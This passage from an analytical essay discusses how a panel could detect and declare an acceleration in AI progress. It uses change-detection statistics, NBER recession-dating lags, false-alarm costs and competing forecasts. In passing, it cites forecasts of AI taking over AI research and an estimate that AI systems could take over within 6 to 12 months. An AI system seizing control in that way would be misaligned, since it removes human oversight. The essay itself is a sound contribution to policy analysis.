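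Progress may also speed up gradually rather than all at once. *A Change Dynamic Model for the Online Detection of Gradual Change* (2022) found that methods designed for sudden breaks can misdate slow changes or miss them. A runaway process would be easier to detect. Liang, Tartakovsky and Veeravalli (2021), in *Quickest Change Detection with Non-Stationary Post-Change Observations*, studied changes that grow exponentially, as infections do early in a pandemic wave. By their formula, if the departure from the old trend doubled every month, requiring odds of 10,000 to 1 instead of 100 to 1 before declaring an acceleration would add only about half a month to the wait. A moderate acceleration is therefore the hardest to confirm. An explosive one would be obvious soon after it began, though perhaps not soon enough for people to respond in time.

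Analysts can make the delay much longer by tracking the monthly change in an index instead of comparing the index with its old trend. An acceleration is a rise in the monthly change, but Cao and colleagues point out that subtracting one noisy reading from the next doubles the variance of the noise. In the example, an analyst who applied Page's rule to the monthly changes, and treated each as separate evidence, would need about 14 years to reach odds of 100 to 1 that the pace had doubled, versus about 6 months when comparing the index with its old trend.

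### What a delay lets through

The NBER committee has taken between 4 months (for the February 2020 peak) and 21 months (for the March 1991 trough) to announce a turning point. The next table applies these lags, and the committee's longest lag for a peak, to an AI acceleration. It shows how much progress would happen before the announcement, in months of progress at the old pace. In the last column, the pace starts at double the old pace and then doubles every year, so the progress during a lag of *L* months is (24 / ln 2) × (2^(*L*/12) − 1).

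| Announcement lag | Progress at a steady double pace | Progress if the pace also doubles yearly |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 8 months | 9 months |
| 12 months | 24 months | 35 months |
| 21 months | 42 months | 82 months |

These figures are also illustrations. Nobody has shown that the pace of AI progress doubles every year, and part of each total would have happened without acceleration. After a 12-month lag, acceleration accounts for 12 of the 24 months of progress in the middle column and 23 of the 35 in the last. But the table shows why a lag that is harmless for recessions may not be harmless for AI. Tripling the lag triples the progress made before the declaration if the pace doubles once and then holds steady, and almost quadruples it if the pace keeps rising.

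Counting months of extra progress does not measure harm, however. An extra 24 months of progress could be dangerous, useful or barely noticeable outside the AI companies, depending on what the new systems can do and how quickly people put them to use. Informed people disagree sharply about both.

### Two views of how much a year matters

The AI Futures Project is the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research that year. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), published on 10 November 2026 after METR's assessment of Anthropic, forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. The term refers roughly to the point when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. The update also gave a 35–65% chance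 that AI would surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

The group based its 2027 date on several estimates. Extrapolating the recent improvement in AI's research taste (its judgement about what to try next) gave July or September 2027. Extrapolating from staff reports of uplift gave mid-2028. The group's full model, restricted to simulations that matched METR's estimate of AI's contribution, gave a median of February 2027. Requiring the simulations to also match a slower pace in May gave a later date.

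If these forecasts are right, a declaration on the NBER committee's timetable could come too late to serve as a warning. A 21-month lag starting in October 2025, METR's dividing line between the two periods, would end in July 2027, around the time the superhuman researcher might arrive. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports an even shorter estimate from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months and wants a pause until alignment and security are much better.

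The forecasts have changed quickly, though. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, and they later raised that figure to about 75%. In the spring, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group's August update, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), changed little. Even the group's most aggressive model at the time gave less than a 4% chance of the speed-up that METR's report implied for November. That report was the biggest reason for the November revision, and much of the new urgency therefore depends on evidence that Anthropic redacted.

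Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) take a different view in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, published the same day as the AI Futures Project's update. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and consider AI a transformative technology. But they argue that people and organisations will change more slowly than the technology, and that this slower change will determine how quickly AI affects society. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years.

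They also doubt that AI is close to taking over research. Most tests use tasks whose answers are easy to check, and they see a growing gap between how AI performs on those tasks and on open-ended ones. In their own first evaluation, AI agents attempted open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. METR's judgement about Anthropic also covers only well-specified tasks, so that judgement and their finding could both be correct.

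*I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) accepts more of METR's evidence but argues that faster AI research does not show that AI will soon surpass experts in other fields, where progress may depend on collecting data outside the laboratory. Tadepalli also thinks that extra computing power for experiments probably explains much of the acceleration. METR had ruled out only faster growth in the computing power used for training. If he is right, the faster pace may depend more on continued spending than on AI improving itself.

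The main disagreement is about how soon greater capability leads to greater danger. If the AI Futures Project is right, a year's delay could use up the whole period in which governments can still act. If Kapoor and colleagues are right, hospitals, courts and employers would take years to put to use what the models could already do, so a panel that was a year late would usually leave time to adapt. Their argument is weaker for some kinds of misuse, because a criminal can use a new model to break into a hospital's computers before the hospital adopts it.

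Recent forecasting errors give some reason to worry more about delay. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, the public and AI experts all underestimated that progress, while AI company leaders slightly overestimated it. But the forecasts were about AI's capabilities, not how quickly society would change, so they don't settle the dispute with Kapoor and colleagues.

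### The price of a false alarm

A false alarm also does harm, and how much depends on how governments respond. If it triggers a one-month pause, a month of ordinary progress is lost. That is much less than the 24 months in the table above, but the two figures measure different things. A pause delays medicines and other benefits as well as dangers. It also interrupts work on making AI safe, if that work needs the newest models.

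Restrictions can also outlast the alarm that produced them. Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing down can provide valuable time, but warn against making the status quo a goal in itself. They cite bans on legal advice from AI and resistance to self-driving cars, even though the cars are safer than human drivers. If a temporary pause became a permanent rule, the harm would keep growing for years.

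People also stop listening to an alarm that is often wrong. *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes a hospital tool for predicting sepsis that missed two-thirds of cases even though it swamped doctors with false alerts.

A simple rule shows how to weigh the two errors. If a false alarm costs *F* and a missed acceleration costs *M*, a panel should declare once the probability of an acceleration exceeds:

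*F* / (*F* + *M*)

If a false alarm and a miss are equally bad, the threshold for declaring an acceleration is a probability of 50%. If a miss is nine times as bad, the threshold falls to 10%. In April 2010 Frankel was content for the NBER committee to hold off on announcing the 2009 trough because he put the chance of a relapse at more than 1%. A 99% threshold makes sense only if a false alarm is 99 times as bad as a miss. That ratio might be reasonable for a body whose main product is a permanent chronology, but it would be hard to defend for a warning about AI.

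The rule is too simple in one respect, because a panel that makes no declaration this month can still make one next month. Waiting then means one more month of delay, which may be worthwhile if the next month's data are likely to be informative. In the slope example they usually would be, because six months after the break, the next reading adds almost as much evidence as the first five combined. A short extra wait is therefore most valuable when a panel is close to a decision, and least valuable when no new model is due.

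### A late date, an automatic trigger or a provisional signal

A panel modelled closely on the NBER committee would publish a single firm date long after AI progress had accelerated. People could rely on that date, and researchers could use it to test faster methods, as they do with the committee's dates. But the panel would work as a safeguard only if another body had already acted, as the Federal Reserve did in 2008. In AI, no institution has comparable evidence and authority.

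An automatic trigger would respond as soon as the data came out. Its designers would have to accept false alarms like the Sahm rule's in 2024, and they would have no past accelerations to test the formula on. Companies could also game a published threshold, for example by delaying the release of a model that would cross it. A trigger is therefore best suited to steps that impose little burden and are easy to reverse, such as requiring companies to report more often.

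The third design is a quick provisional signal that the panel later confirms or withdraws. It resembles a method that the mathematician Albert Shiryaev developed in the 1960s. Karunamuni and Zhang explain in *Empirical Bayes Detection of a Change in Distribution* that his rule raises an alarm once the probability that a change has occurred passes a fixed threshold. The panel would use a lower threshold for the provisional signal and a higher one for confirmation.

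The table applies this to the earlier example, assuming the panel starts with a 4% probability of an acceleration. That is close to the upper limit that the AI Futures Project's August models implied for a speed-up of 1.7 times.

| Probability required | Months if the pace doubles | Months if it rises by 30% | Signals that would be false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.8 | 8.4 | 9 in 10 |
| 50% | 5.6 | 12.4 | 1 in 2 |
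| 99% | 7.5 | 16.7 | 1 in 100 |

A signal sent at 10% probability would come early but would nearly always be wrong. One sent at 50% would come two to four months before confirmation at 99%, but would be wrong half the time. The time saved could be larger in practice, because committees often wait long after they have a probable answer. The euro area committee published its likely date for the 2013 trough 16 months before making it official.

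Confirming an early signal requires different evidence from the data that produced it. In 2024, the final warning from Michaillat's recession algorithm repeated the mistake of its early warning because both relied on unemployment and job vacancies. An AI panel could base its early signal on public benchmarks, then use companies' internal records to confirm or withdraw it.

The panel should also set an expiry date for each signal. Without one, members might leave a doubtful signal in place to avoid admitting a mistake, and companies would press them to withdraw a sound one. If a signal lapsed after six months unless the panel gave reasons for renewing it, withdrawals would be routine. The panel would also have to publish its probability each time, since newspapers might otherwise report a provisional signal as a final verdict.

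The hardest choice is which actions to take at each stage. Tighter security, more frequent reporting and access for outside evaluators would do little harm if the alarm proved false, so they could begin with the provisional signal. So could the measures Kapoor and colleagues favour to make society more resilient, many of which would be worthwhile even without an acceleration. Governments would normally wait for confirmation before imposing a long halt to development. But if the AI Futures Project is right, confirmation might come too late, and governments would have to begin at least a short pause in response to a signal with an even chance of being wrong.
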